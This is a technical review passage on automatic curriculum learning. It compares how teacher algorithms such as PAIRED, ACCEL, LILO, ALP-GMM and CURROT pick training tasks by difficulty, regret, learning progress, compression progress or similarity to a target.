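Tzannetos and colleagues object that the two limits need tuning for each domain and as the student progresses.

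*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) replaces the limits with a contest between two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts in the environment for a while, and Bob must then repeat or undo what Alice did. Alice gets a larger reward when Bob takes longer than Alice did, which encourages tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob. Every repeat task is possible because Alice has just done it. Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward should lead Alice to keep sending Bob to a familiar state if Bob still has trouble getting there.

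Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, point out that this method needs an environment that the agents can reset or reverse, and that it can only set goals that the acting agent has already reached. Their own teacher, AMIGo, never acts in the environment. It looks at the start of a level made of square tiles and picks one tile, which the student must change, for example by moving onto it or opening a door there. The teacher's reward depends on t, the number of steps the student takes:

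- +α if the student succeeds and t is at least a threshold t*;
- −β if the student succeeds sooner or never succeeds.

When AMIGo's threshold is five steps, a goal that takes the student three steps reduces the teacher's reward, and one that takes seven increases it. The threshold rises by one each time the student reaches ten goals in a row that each take more steps than the threshold. In early tests, a fixed threshold could also produce a curriculum, but Campero and colleagues would have had to set it separately for each environment. Of the methods tested on six exploration tasks, only AMIGo obtained any of the environment's own reward on some of the hardest. The teacher and student also earn reward when the student solves the full task, so AMIGo doesn't rely on difficulty alone.

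POET, a method from 2019, evolves pairs of levels and agents. In a walking simulator, it keeps a level only if the agent's return is between 50 and 300. People set these limits by hand, and they would not work in a maze where the agent gets one point for reaching the exit.

### Regret and impossible levels

If the teacher is rewarded whenever the student does badly, its best strategy is to build impossible levels, such as a maze with the exit walled in. Every student gets the minimum return on these levels and learns nothing.

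Regret avoids this by comparing the expected return of the student's policy, V(π), with that of the best policy for the same level, V(π*). Regret is zero on an impossible level, where both returns are equally low, and on a mastered level, where both are equally high. It is positive only if the student could do better. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) also notes that maximising regret favours the simplest levels the student cannot yet solve.

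The best policy for a new level is normally unknown, so the teacher has to estimate regret. PAIRED, the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the student, or protagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's. If the antagonist scores 0.8 on a maze and the student 0.3, the teacher earns 0.5. If the exit is walled in, neither agent scores and the teacher earns nothing, so it has an incentive to build levels that at least one agent can solve. Once the student catches up on these, the teacher has to build harder ones.

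PAIRED's main theoretical attraction is a guarantee about a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If training reaches one, the student's policy minimises its largest regret over all possible levels:

min over π of the maximum over levels of V(π*) − V(π).

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* interprets this as a student that can solve every solvable level. It also warns that systems of several learning agents may never reach an equilibrium, and that teachers like PAIRED's are hard to train because their rewards are sparse and arrive late. In a racing game, Jiang found that PAIRED often exploited accidental differences between its two agents and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

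Even with perfect training, the guarantee concerns the worst level, not average performance on a target distribution. Suppose one policy has a regret of 0.3 on every level, while another has a regret of 0.4 on 1% of levels and zero on the rest. The first policy is better by worst-case regret, although its average regret is 75 times as high.

### Searching for high-regret levels

Prioritized Level Replay avoids training a teacher network, since it finds its high-regret levels by random search. One common estimate of regret, positive value loss, uses predictions that many reinforcement learning algorithms already make. At each step t the student predicts how much reward it will still earn, and δ_t is the error that the next step reveals in this prediction, positive if things went better than predicted. For an attempt of about T steps, the score is

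(1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0),

where γ and λ are settings that give later errors less weight. The score is high if the student sometimes does much better than it predicts, as it may on a level it is just starting to solve. It is near zero if the student correctly predicts constant success or constant failure.

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the probability of replaying stored level i as

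P_i = (1 − τ) w_i / Σ w_j + τ a_i / Σ a_j.

Here w_i = (1/rank_i)^{1/β}, where the highest-scoring level has rank 1, and a_i measures how long ago the teacher last used the level. The setting β controls how strongly the teacher prefers high ranks. With β = 1 and four stored levels, the first term gives them shares of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The second term brings back levels whose scores may be out of date, and τ sets its weight.

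In a later version, the student tries out new random levels but trains only on replayed ones. It therefore learns from less of the experience it collects, but this restriction extends the minimax-regret guarantee to Prioritized Level Replay, again assuming that training reaches equilibrium.

Random search has trouble finding complex levels, because a random draw from a large space seldom produces a level just beyond the student's current ability. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, builds on levels it has already found:

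1. The teacher replays a stored level, and the student trains on it.
2. The teacher makes a few random edits, such as adding or removing walls.
3. The student tries the edited level without training on it.
4. The teacher stores the new level if its estimated regret is high enough.

Editing levels works if small edits usually cause small changes in regret. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its levels soon had more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. On unseen test mazes, ACCEL's overall success rate across five training runs was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for Prioritized Level Replay. In the walking simulator, ACCEL reached levels about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the experience, because it trains a single agent instead of a population.

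### Choosing problems for language models

LILO applies learnability to mathematics questions. At each training step, it draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest estimated p(1 − p). Foster and colleagues tested it with two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three training algorithms, using school mathematics from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH, and ORZ57K, a larger collection from several sources.

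| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares how many steps it took to match the best accuracy without LILO. It leaves out the time spent on the extra attempts, which raised the time per step from 220 to 280 seconds for PPO and from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds for VinePPO. PPO's 2.5-fold reduction in steps on MATH is therefore closer to a twofold reduction in time. With PPO, training on all the extra attempts without selection could rival LILO's accuracy but took considerably longer.

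Foster and colleagues also describe a case in which training on questions with high learnability barely improved test performance. They continued training a model that had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, using the many questions it still solved only some of the time. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the relationship between the two.

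### Making new problems as the model improves

LILO can only choose from a fixed set of questions. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Learning* that any such set becomes less useful as the model masters more of it, so they use generators that can produce unlimited problems from a few settings. In the number puzzle Countdown, for instance, the settings include how many numbers the model must combine and how large they are. Each combination of settings is a level, and the teacher looks for levels with high regret.

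Faro and colleagues treat one success on a problem as evidence that the model could solve it every time. If s of n attempts succeed, they therefore estimate regret as 1 − s/n, or as zero if none succeed. The teacher averages these estimates over recent problems from a level, trains the model more on levels with high averages, and creates new levels by changing one setting of an existing level. It most often changes levels with success rates between 5% and 95%, and it also tries some random levels.

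The longest experiments used Dice, a task that requires calculating the exact probability of a result when several dice are rolled. After 500 training steps, the full method reached 71.8% accuracy on levels held out from training, while the best competing method reached 33.3%. Tests with parts of the method removed help explain the difference.

| How the teacher chooses levels | Source of new levels | Accuracy |
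|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 31.9% |
| By regret | none | 31.2% |
| By regret | random draws | 33.5% |
| At random | small changes | 47.1% |
| By regret | small changes | 62.5% |
| By regret (full method) | both | 71.8% |

With a fixed set of levels, choosing by regret did no better than choosing at random. Regret became useful once the teacher could build new levels from those it had chosen. The increase from 47.1% to 62.5% slightly overstates the effect of regret, because the random version also changed all levels equally often instead of focusing on those of medium difficulty. Its results also varied widely between runs.

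The gains were smaller in the three tasks that ran for only 200 steps with models from the Qwen3 family. Accuracy in Countdown was 50.9%, compared with 44.7% for the best competing method, and accuracy in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban was 45.2%, compared with 41.1%. The gain was larger, from 52.0% to 73.7%, in another 500-step experiment, which used a different model and a task about finding the largest island on a grid. All these tests cover a wide range of held-out levels from the same generator, which suits a teacher that keeps expanding the range of levels it uses.

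### Levels written as code

Dreaming in Code uses a language model to write whole environments. Its target is the ordinary version of Craftax, which Pappalardo and colleagues also used. The teacher first picks a stored level that the student solves at least half the time, but whose existing variants the student solves less than a quarter of the time. It is more likely to pick qualifying levels with higher p(1 − p). The language model receives a description of the level and the student's results, describes a new variant and writes it as a Python program. It can change the landscape, the student's starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. If the program runs, the student trains on the new variant, and the teacher later replays stored levels according to their learnability. At least 20% of training always takes place in the target game.

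A success rate measures difficulty only if the student is trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives many small rewards early on, and the student could collect these and ignore the goal of a generated level. The teacher would then misclassify the level as too hard. Mitsides and colleagues solve this by giving the student a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice its current average return in the target game.

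After two billion training steps, Dreaming in Code achieved an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds. The best of the other methods, given the same amount of training and tested on the same number of unseen worlds, was the same student with no curriculum, which scored 41.59. The largest differences came late in the game. Dreaming in Code's students made iron armour in 47% of attempts, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of attempts, which no student from the other methods managed.

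Choosing starting levels at random instead of by learnability reduced the return modestly, to 46.44, but success against the gnome warrior fell below 1%. Removing other parts of the method lowered the average return more. It fell to 42.82 when the language model could set goals but not change the levels, and to 41.12, no better than with no curriculum, when the model received neither the starting level nor the student's results. The other curriculum methods could choose only between random landscapes, so the comparison with them doesn't isolate the effect of learnability.

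### The five tasks scored by difficulty

The table below gives the learnability of each of the five tasks from the earlier example. It also gives the average regret estimate that Faro and colleagues' formula would produce from eight attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p.

| Task | Success rate p | Learnability | Regret estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
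| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated skill | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Stepping stone | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Both scores rule out the mastered and impossible tasks. Learnability still ranks the stepping stone third, behind the coin flip and the unrelated skill. The regret estimate ranks it first, but only because it gives high scores to tasks with low but nonzero success rates. If the unrelated skill started with a success rate of 0.20 and the stepping stone with 0.50, the estimate would rank the unrelated skill first.

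Even the best policy wins only half the coin flips. If p* were known to be 0.5, the original formula p(p* − p) would score the task zero at that win rate. Setting p* to 1 instead gives the task the highest possible learnability, and practice never lowers that score. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that learnability doesn't measure whether a question is relevant to the final test. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also tracking how fast the success rate changes, since it would not change at all on a purely random task.

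## The case for learning progress and compression

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement as early as 1991. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), he argues that the value of an experience depends on whether the learner is getting better, not on how new or difficult the experience is. Schmidhuber calls it boring for an agent to sit always in the dark, because it soon predicts everything it sees and can't improve further. He also calls a noisy TV boring, because the agent never gets better at predicting what comes next.

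Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that large errors would shrink with practice. His 1991 version rewarded the reduction in error instead. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues, who worked on robots that learn somewhat like children, called this reduction learning progress.

The view also conflicts with the idea of a best success rate. Schmidhuber rejects any fixed ideal mix of the expected and the unexpected, since the right mix depends on what the learner knows and how it learns. He describes learning to juggle three balls for one second, then two, then four. If success had meant juggling for a full minute, his success rate and p(1 − p) would both have stayed at zero during those early gains.

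### Slopes as rewards

Matiisen and colleagues treat the choice of task as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the coins between trying machines and playing the best one so far. Here each machine is a task, and the reward is the change in the student's score. The rewards change over time because the student's score on a task stops improving once the student has mastered it.

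The rewards for each task add up to the total rise in its score. If the score goes from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.6, the teacher receives rewards of 0.2 and 0.3, which total 0.5. A teacher that maximises its total reward therefore also maximises the sum of the final scores on all the tasks. Ideally, it starts by sampling tasks evenly, shifts practice to the first task that improves, and moves on when that task's score levels off.

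The simplest of their four algorithms keeps a running average Q for each task and updates it after each reward r:

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q.

The setting α controls how quickly old rewards lose influence. The teacher usually picks the task with the highest Q but sometimes picks one at random. Another algorithm gives the student the same task several times in a row and fits a line to the scores. A more efficient variant fits the line to the most recent scores, whenever they occurred. The last algorithm keeps recent rewards for each task, draws one of them at random per task, and picks the task with the highest draw.

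A student can also get worse at one task while it practises another. *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that a curriculum cannot speed up learning without some forgetting, but the proof assumes bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. Matiisen and colleagues deal with forgetting by ignoring the sign of the slope of each task's score, so a task whose score is falling gets as much practice as one whose score is rising equally fast.

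In their experiments on adding numbers of up to nine digits, ignoring the sign of score changes improved almost all the algorithms, though no single algorithm was best in both versions of the experiment. Ignoring the sign also means that the teacher's rewards no longer add up to the student's overall gain. If the student's score on a task falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then recovers, the teacher earns 0.6 although the student has gained nothing overall.

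*Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) uses signed learning progress, so a drop in the student's performance lowers the teacher's reward. The teacher is a reinforcement learning agent that loses a point at every step until the student reaches a set level of performance, and the student's improvement at each step is added to this reward. Because the improvements add up to the difference between final and initial performance, a standard result on reward shaping implies that adding them does not change which teaching policy is best. The teacher just gets earlier feedback on whether a choice helped, and in the paper's tests it learned a more effective policy with this addition than without it.

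### Task spaces too large to list

A running average for each task only works if the tasks form a short list. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, extended learning progress to generators with continuous settings. Their method, ALP-GMM, works as follows:

1. The teacher chooses a setting, and the student attempts one level built from it and gets a return r_new.
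2. The teacher looks up the most similar setting in its entire history, with return r_old, and records the absolute learning progress |r_new − r_old|.
3. From time to time, it fits a mix of two to ten bell curves to the latest 250 settings and their progress values, so that each curve covers a region of similar settings and progress.
4. It picks a curve with probability proportional to the curve's average progress, and draws the next setting from it. One setting in five is completely random.

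Portelas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walker that has to cross tracks with stumps. Two settings control the height and spacing of the stumps. They then raised the maximum height, which added more and more tracks the walker could not cross, but kept the test tracks the same. The table gives the average share of test tracks that students mastered over 32 runs.

| Teacher | Stumps up to height 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
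|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3% | 27.6% | 24.1% |
| RIAC | 32.1% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Uniform sampling | 18.2% | 17.4% | 12.6% |

RIAC divides the settings into boxes and compares old and new returns within each box. Covar-GMM resembles ALP-GMM but ignores falling scores and uses only recent data, so its lower results may partly reflect forgetting. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 17 percentage points.

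The progress-based teachers' advantage over uniform sampling depended on the student. A four-legged walker could learn almost every track, and uniform sampling and the three progress-based teachers all reached nearly 100%. For a walker with short legs, which could cross few of the tracks, ALP-GMM reached 14.9%, while a sequence designed by the researchers exceeded 20% because it started in the small region of easy tracks.

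On a harder course with 12 settings, two of which changed only the colours, ALP-GMM overtook the researchers' sequence late in training and finished at 80%, against 68%. That sequence ended with only the hardest tracks, and Portelas and colleagues attribute its weaker results to students forgetting the easier ones. The test tracks covered the whole range of settings evenly, which suited a teacher designed to improve students across that range.

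### Prediction gain

Progress can also show up in the student's predictions. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, compared several such measures on networks that learn to predict sequences. Their students learned from examples, not from rewards. The loss on an example x is L(x, θ) = −log p(x), where θ stands for the network's weights and p(x) is the probability it gives to x. If training on x changes the weights to θ′, the prediction gain is

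L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′).

The weakness of this measure is that it tests the student on the example it has just studied. A student who has just seen the answer to a question will do better on that question, whether or not it has learned anything general. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example and α the size of the training step. For small steps, the average prediction gain is roughly

α E‖g‖² = α‖E g‖² + α Var(g),

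where E denotes the average over examples. The first term on the right is the true progress on the task. The second measures how much the examples pull the network in different directions, so if two tasks offer equal true progress, prediction gain favours the noisier one.

Testing on a fresh example from the same task removes this bias, but makes each measurement less precise. Graves and colleagues call this self prediction gain. They also tried testing on a fresh example from the target task, which is the most direct measure but is noisy and gives little guidance early in training. In every case they divide the gain by the time needed to process the example, because a task that takes longer should have to offer more progress.

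### Description length and complexity gain

The loss in these formulas is also a length. A good code gives short labels to likely events and long ones to unlikely events, and an event with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A network that predicts its data well can therefore compress the data. But the network itself also takes bits to describe, and a network that simply memorised everything would only move the data into the weights. Two-part description length counts both:

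total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and the data encoded with it. A more complicated model is better only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the description of the model.

Graves and colleagues use this to justify a second family of scores, complexity gain, which measures how many bits an example adds to the model. If training adds complexity only when it saves more bits in describing the data than it adds to the model, the examples that add the most bits should be those that teach the most general lessons. To measure complexity, they train a network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and calculate how far that distribution has moved from a simpler reference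 distribution. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) objects that the network has to learn this reference distribution only for the measurement.

The results depended heavily on the estimator. In one experiment, a network had to read a sequence and repeat it a given number of times. There were 169 tasks, and the target combined the longest sequence with the most repeats. The network learned nothing when trained on the target alone. With a gradient-based version of complexity gain, it solved the target about twice as fast as with uniform sampling. The version that directly measured the change in complexity chose tasks almost uniformly. Prediction gain was somewhat faster than uniform sampling, but an approximation to it that needed less computation did much worse.

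The results were different on bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks, where prediction gain clearly improved both learning speed and the number of tasks solved. The gradient-based complexity gain was faster than uniform sampling at first but slightly slower later. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling a surprisingly strong benchmark. They suspect that the tasks a network is learning fastest also produce the largest gradients, so training on a mixture of tasks already focuses on them to some extent.

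### Compression progress and three strings

Compression progress is the fall in the total description length, not the rise in the model's part of it. Suppose training increases the model from 50 to 90 bits and cuts the data's part from 900 to 700. The complexity gain is 40 bits, but the compression progress is 160, since the total falls from 950 to 790. Schmidhuber's intrinsic reward is

r = C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h),

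where h is everything the agent has experienced so far and C is the number of bits needed to encode it. Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve by collecting easier data.

Compression progress is easy to confuse with compressibility or its opposite. Consider three strings of 1,000 bits each.

| String | Bits at first | Bits after learning | Saved |
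|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Output of a short hidden rule | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |
| True noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The student can immediately describe the zeros in 20 bits. The second string looks random until the student finds the rule that produces it, after which the rule and its inputs take 120 bits. A teacher that rewards compressibility selects the zeros. A teacher that rewards incompressibility, as prediction error does, cannot at first distinguish the second string from the noise, and selects the noise once the student has found the rule. Only a teacher that rewards compression progress selects the second string, and it stops selecting it once the student knows the rule.

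None of the three scores includes a measure of progress on the target task. The hidden rule might be useful, or it might describe the flashing of a light that is irrelevant to the agent's task. Schmidhuber accepts that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside. In arguing for curiosity, he assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with such problems, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

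### Rewarding regularity directly

Sancaktar and colleagues (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, found a use for compressibility as a reward, even though an agent rewarded for compressibility alone could just stare at a blank wall. Their simulated robot plays with objects before it receives any task. One version of the reward rounds the distance between each pair of objects along two axes. The scene is more regular when the same distances recur more often. Four blocks in an evenly spaced row have only three different distances among their six pairs, while four scattered blocks may have six.

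The robot plans its actions with several learned models of the world. It earns reward for regularity and also for situations in which those models disagree, because disagreement suggests that there is still something to learn. With both rewards, the robot built varied regular structures during play. This play significantly improved its later performance on tasks that also favour regularity, most notably assembly, without further training on them. The result supports regularity as a bias for robots that will build orderly things, but gives no reason to expect the same benefit when the target task has nothing to do with order.

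### Predicting progress before paying for it

In the example of the three strings, the teacher finds out that the hidden rule saves 880 bits only after the student has found the rule. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, regard this as the main gap in the theory. Learning progress, information gain and compression progress all measure what the learner gained from past computation, but a teacher that invents tasks has to decide where to use computation next.

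One could train another model to predict progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber list three difficulties. The correct prediction changes as the student learns. Each training label may require a whole round of training. And when the student learns from many examples together, it is hard to tell which ones caused the improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask the more basic question of whether past progress on a piece of data helps predict how much progress remains.

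They represent the learner's compressed experience and the new data as one string, x. They define a model as a set of strings that contains x. The learner describes x by first describing the set and then specifying which member is x. Suppose every second bit of a 1,000-bit string is zero. Describing the set of all such strings might take 30 bits, and identifying one member takes 500 more, so the total falls from 1,000 bits to about 530.

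As the learner considers more complex models, the total description length usually stays flat, because each extra bit of model only memorises data and saves one bit elsewhere. Occasionally a slightly more complex model captures a real pattern and the total drops. The stagnation length is t − m, where t is the complexity the search has reached and m is the complexity of the model at the last such drop.

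Herrmann and Schmidhuber then count strings. If the best total so far is k bits, roughly 2^(k−m) strings fit the history and have no further drop, while roughly 2^(k−t) fit it and do have one. If all these strings are equally likely, the chance of another drop is about

2^(k−t) / 2^(k−m) = 2^−(t−m).

After a stagnation of 10 bits, this probability is about one in a thousand, and after 20 bits it is about one in a million. The expected number of bits still to save falls at the same rate. These figures are approximate because the proof allows an extra factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so the formula is not very informative for short stagnations.

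The number of bits a further drop would save depends on which strings the world tends to produce. The Length Prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, and under it a further drop saves only about 2 bits on average. The Algorithmic Prior favours strings that short programs can produce, and under it a drop removes about half the distance between k and t. If k is 500 and t is 300, that is 100 bits. A drop is also about 199 times as likely as under the Length Prior, so the expected progress is nearly 10,000 times as large. The Speed Prior also penalises long computations. It leaves almost no expected progress, because under it a learner would already have found any quick improvement.

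The theory gives little weight to the size or frequency of earlier drops and far more to the timing of the last one. Practical teachers usually rely on the size of recent gains instead. With α = 0.1, the running average used by Matiisen and colleagues gives a value of about 0.010 to a task whose score once rose by 0.3 and then stayed flat for ten rounds of practice, but only 0.005 to a task whose score has just risen by 0.05. On Herrmann and Schmidhuber's account, the second task is the better choice if the two are otherwise equal.

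They tested the prediction by running every program up to a certain length on three very different kinds of simple computer, each with a limit of 100,000 steps:

- 2-Tag systems, which repeatedly read the start of a word and add symbols to its end: about 120 million programs.
- Rule 110, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours: about 34 million.
- Brainfuck, a minimal programming language: about 2.3 billion.

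When several programs produced the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could track how the shortest available program shrank as they allowed more steps. On all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank towards zero as the time since the last improvement grew. It was highest under the Algorithmic Prior. Under the Speed Prior, it was higher than in theory, especially for Rule 110, where interesting behaviour takes many steps to appear.

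These experiments contain no neural networks, rewards or curricula. They describe the best possible compression at each level of effort, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume, without testing it, that a well-calibrated training process stays near that limit. They also measure stagnation in bits of model complexity, not training steps. To convert bits into running time, they use the Busy Beaver function, the longest time a program of a given length can run before it stops, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A teacher therefore cannot use the theorem to decide how many failed attempts to allow before giving up.

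Stagnation can also mislead a teacher in individual cases. The student makes no progress on the hidden-rule string until it finds the rule, so a teacher that follows the theorem may abandon that string along with the noise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that strings with late breakthroughs exist but are rare under their priors. They also suspect that in rich domains such as biology or the weather, where one discovery tends to lead to another, a long record of progress is a better guide than how recently progress occurred.

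### Learners with limited computing power

Whether a string is noise can depend on the learner. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π. A short program produces all of them, but a simple statistical learner cannot predict the next digit better than chance. The classical theory assigns the string a short description regardless of how long a learner would need to find it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that depend on the learner's computing budget. Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with that budget can extract from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the part it still cannot predict, including the output of pseudorandom number generators, which is fully determined but looks random. If the hidden rule in the second string were such a generator, a student with a small budget could not compress the string, which would be no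 more useful to it than the noise.

Finzi and colleagues draw two conclusions relevant to curricula: computation can create useful information for a learner with limited computation out of data it already has, and the order of the data can change how much the learner extracts. Neither holds in classical information theory, which assumes unlimited computation. They also give practical ways to estimate epiplexity, and report that the estimates track performance on later tasks and help identify changes to the data that improve generalisation. Epiplexity is therefore a candidate score for choosing data, but it measures how much there is to learn without measuring whether a particular target task needs it.

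### Noisy slopes, delays and costs

Even when progress is the right quantity to measure, a teacher has to estimate it from a few attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and the teacher measures its success rate over 20 attempts before practice and 20 after. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.16, so noise can easily hide a real gain of 0.15.

Taking absolute values makes this worse, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If a teacher compares single attempts that earn 0 or 1, and the success rate stays at p, the average absolute difference is 2p(1 − p). This is twice the learnability, so with very few attempts, a score meant to measure change measures difficulty instead. ALP-GMM compares single attempts in this way, although returns in the walking simulator are graded.

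Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but makes the teacher slower to react. A score based on the last hundred attempts keeps showing progress for a while after the student has mastered the task. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes this problem with two tasks, A and B, where learning A makes B easier to learn. Once the student is almost perfect at A, small fluctuations in its score on A still count as absolute progress, while B, which the student has not started to learn, shows none. The teacher may therefore keep choosing A.

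The opposite problem occurs at the start. When the student has made no progress on either task, the teacher picks A and B equally often, so half the practice goes to B, which the student can't learn yet. With ten such tasks in a chain, nine tenths of the practice would be wasted. The paper proposes choosing tasks by how far the student has mastered each one, rather than by progress alone.

Compression progress takes the most computation of these scores. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent has to run both the old and the new compressor over its entire history, and may receive the reward long after the action that led to it. He calls this a heavy burden on the learning algorithm, which has to work out which action to credit. An estimate of the total description length that takes less computation adds up the student's loss on each new example just before the student trains on it. As Herrmann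 and Schmidhuber note, this sum, the area under the training curve, approximates the number of bits needed to describe the model and data together. But each total describes a whole training run, so comparing possible next tasks would still require a separate run for each.

### The five tasks scored by progress

The table below shows the true progress on each of the five tasks from the earlier example, and the average absolute progress a teacher would measure from 20 attempts before practice and 20 after.

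| Task | True progress | Average measured absolute progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.13 |
| Unrelated skill | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Stepping stone | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Ranking tasks by true learning progress removes the coin flip, which scored at or near the top on both novelty and learnability. With 20 attempts, however, measurement error alone gives the coin flip a score close to the stepping stone's, so a teacher would often confuse the two. More attempts would bring the coin flip's score towards zero.

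They would not change the order of the last two tasks, so even a perfectly accurate teacher starts with the unrelated skill. That skill's score falls as the student masters it, and the teacher then switches to the stepping stone. With five tasks, this wastes only some practice. In a task space with thousands of learnable skills, the teacher could use the whole training budget on skills that the target task doesn't require, while still measuring steady progress.

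## The case for steering by the target or by human judgement

Novelty, difficulty and learning progress all come from the student's own experience, so they contain no information about what the learning is for. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. It can always find another arrangement to learn, so it may never learn anything else.

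Two proposals aim to supply the missing information. The first gives the teacher the target, so that it can favour tasks that lead there. The second is for cases where nobody can name a single target, and it uses a language model in place of human judgement to select tasks worth learning.

Supporters of the first proposal have other complaints about scores based on the learner. According to *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), scores such as regret depend on the student's current policy and are sensitive to noise. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, object that existing curricula for language models treat problems as independent options and overlook the structure of the task space.

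SOAR and CompassPlay reward their teachers based on measured progress on the target task. The methods below need only a description of the target, or some attempts at it.

### Moving practice towards the target

Klink and colleagues developed self-paced reinforcement learning in papers from 2020 and 2021. A few numbers, c, describe each task, such as the position and width of a gate that the student has to pass through. The teacher draws training tasks from a probability distribution p over these settings, and μ is the target distribution. In the later version of the method, the teacher updates p by solving

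minimise D_KL(p ‖ μ), subject to E_{c∼p}[V(π, c)] ≥ δ and D_KL(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. V(π, c) is the student's expected return on task c. The first constraint keeps the student's average return at or above δ, and the second limits how far the training distribution can move in one update. When the student clears all the wide gates, its average return is above δ, so the teacher can add narrower gates until the average falls to δ. It can add more once the student improves. The student can start with no success on the target.

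The method has two weak points. If δ is 0.5, a mix of half mastered and half impossible tasks satisfies the first constraint, although the student learns nothing from either half. The KL divergence also compares probabilities task by task and does not measure how far apart the tasks are. If the target gate is 1 metre wide, a teacher that sets only 2-metre gates and one that sets only 8-metre gates both have infinite divergence, because neither ever sets a 1-metre gate.

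In 2022 Klink and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport that reflects how far, at minimum, the tasks in p would have to move to become the tasks in μ. By this measure, the 2-metre gates are 1 metre from the target and the 8-metre gates are 7 metres from it. Their method, CURROT, minimises this distance and requires the student to reach the threshold δ on each training task, not just on average. Its curriculum can pass through 6-metre and 4-metre gates on the way to the target.

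### Similarity multiplied by learnability

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add the target to the learnability score from Tzannetos's earlier work. They begin with the quantity the teacher would like to know, which is how much one training step on task c improves performance on the target. For a small step with learning rate η, this is approximately

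η⟨g(c), g(target)⟩,

where g(c) is the direction of change in the student's network that raises performance on c fastest. The inner product ⟨ , ⟩ is positive when the two directions broadly agree. It is zero when practice on c makes no difference to the target, and negative when practice on c makes the student worse at the target.

Computing these directions for every task would take too much work, so Tzannetos and colleagues study a simple case with two actions per task, one right and one wrong. There, up to a constant, the product splits into three factors:

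Z(c) × Z(target) × similarity(c, target).

Z equals learnability when the best policy always succeeds. If there are several targets, the second factor favours those the student can currently learn. The third favours tasks that resemble the target.

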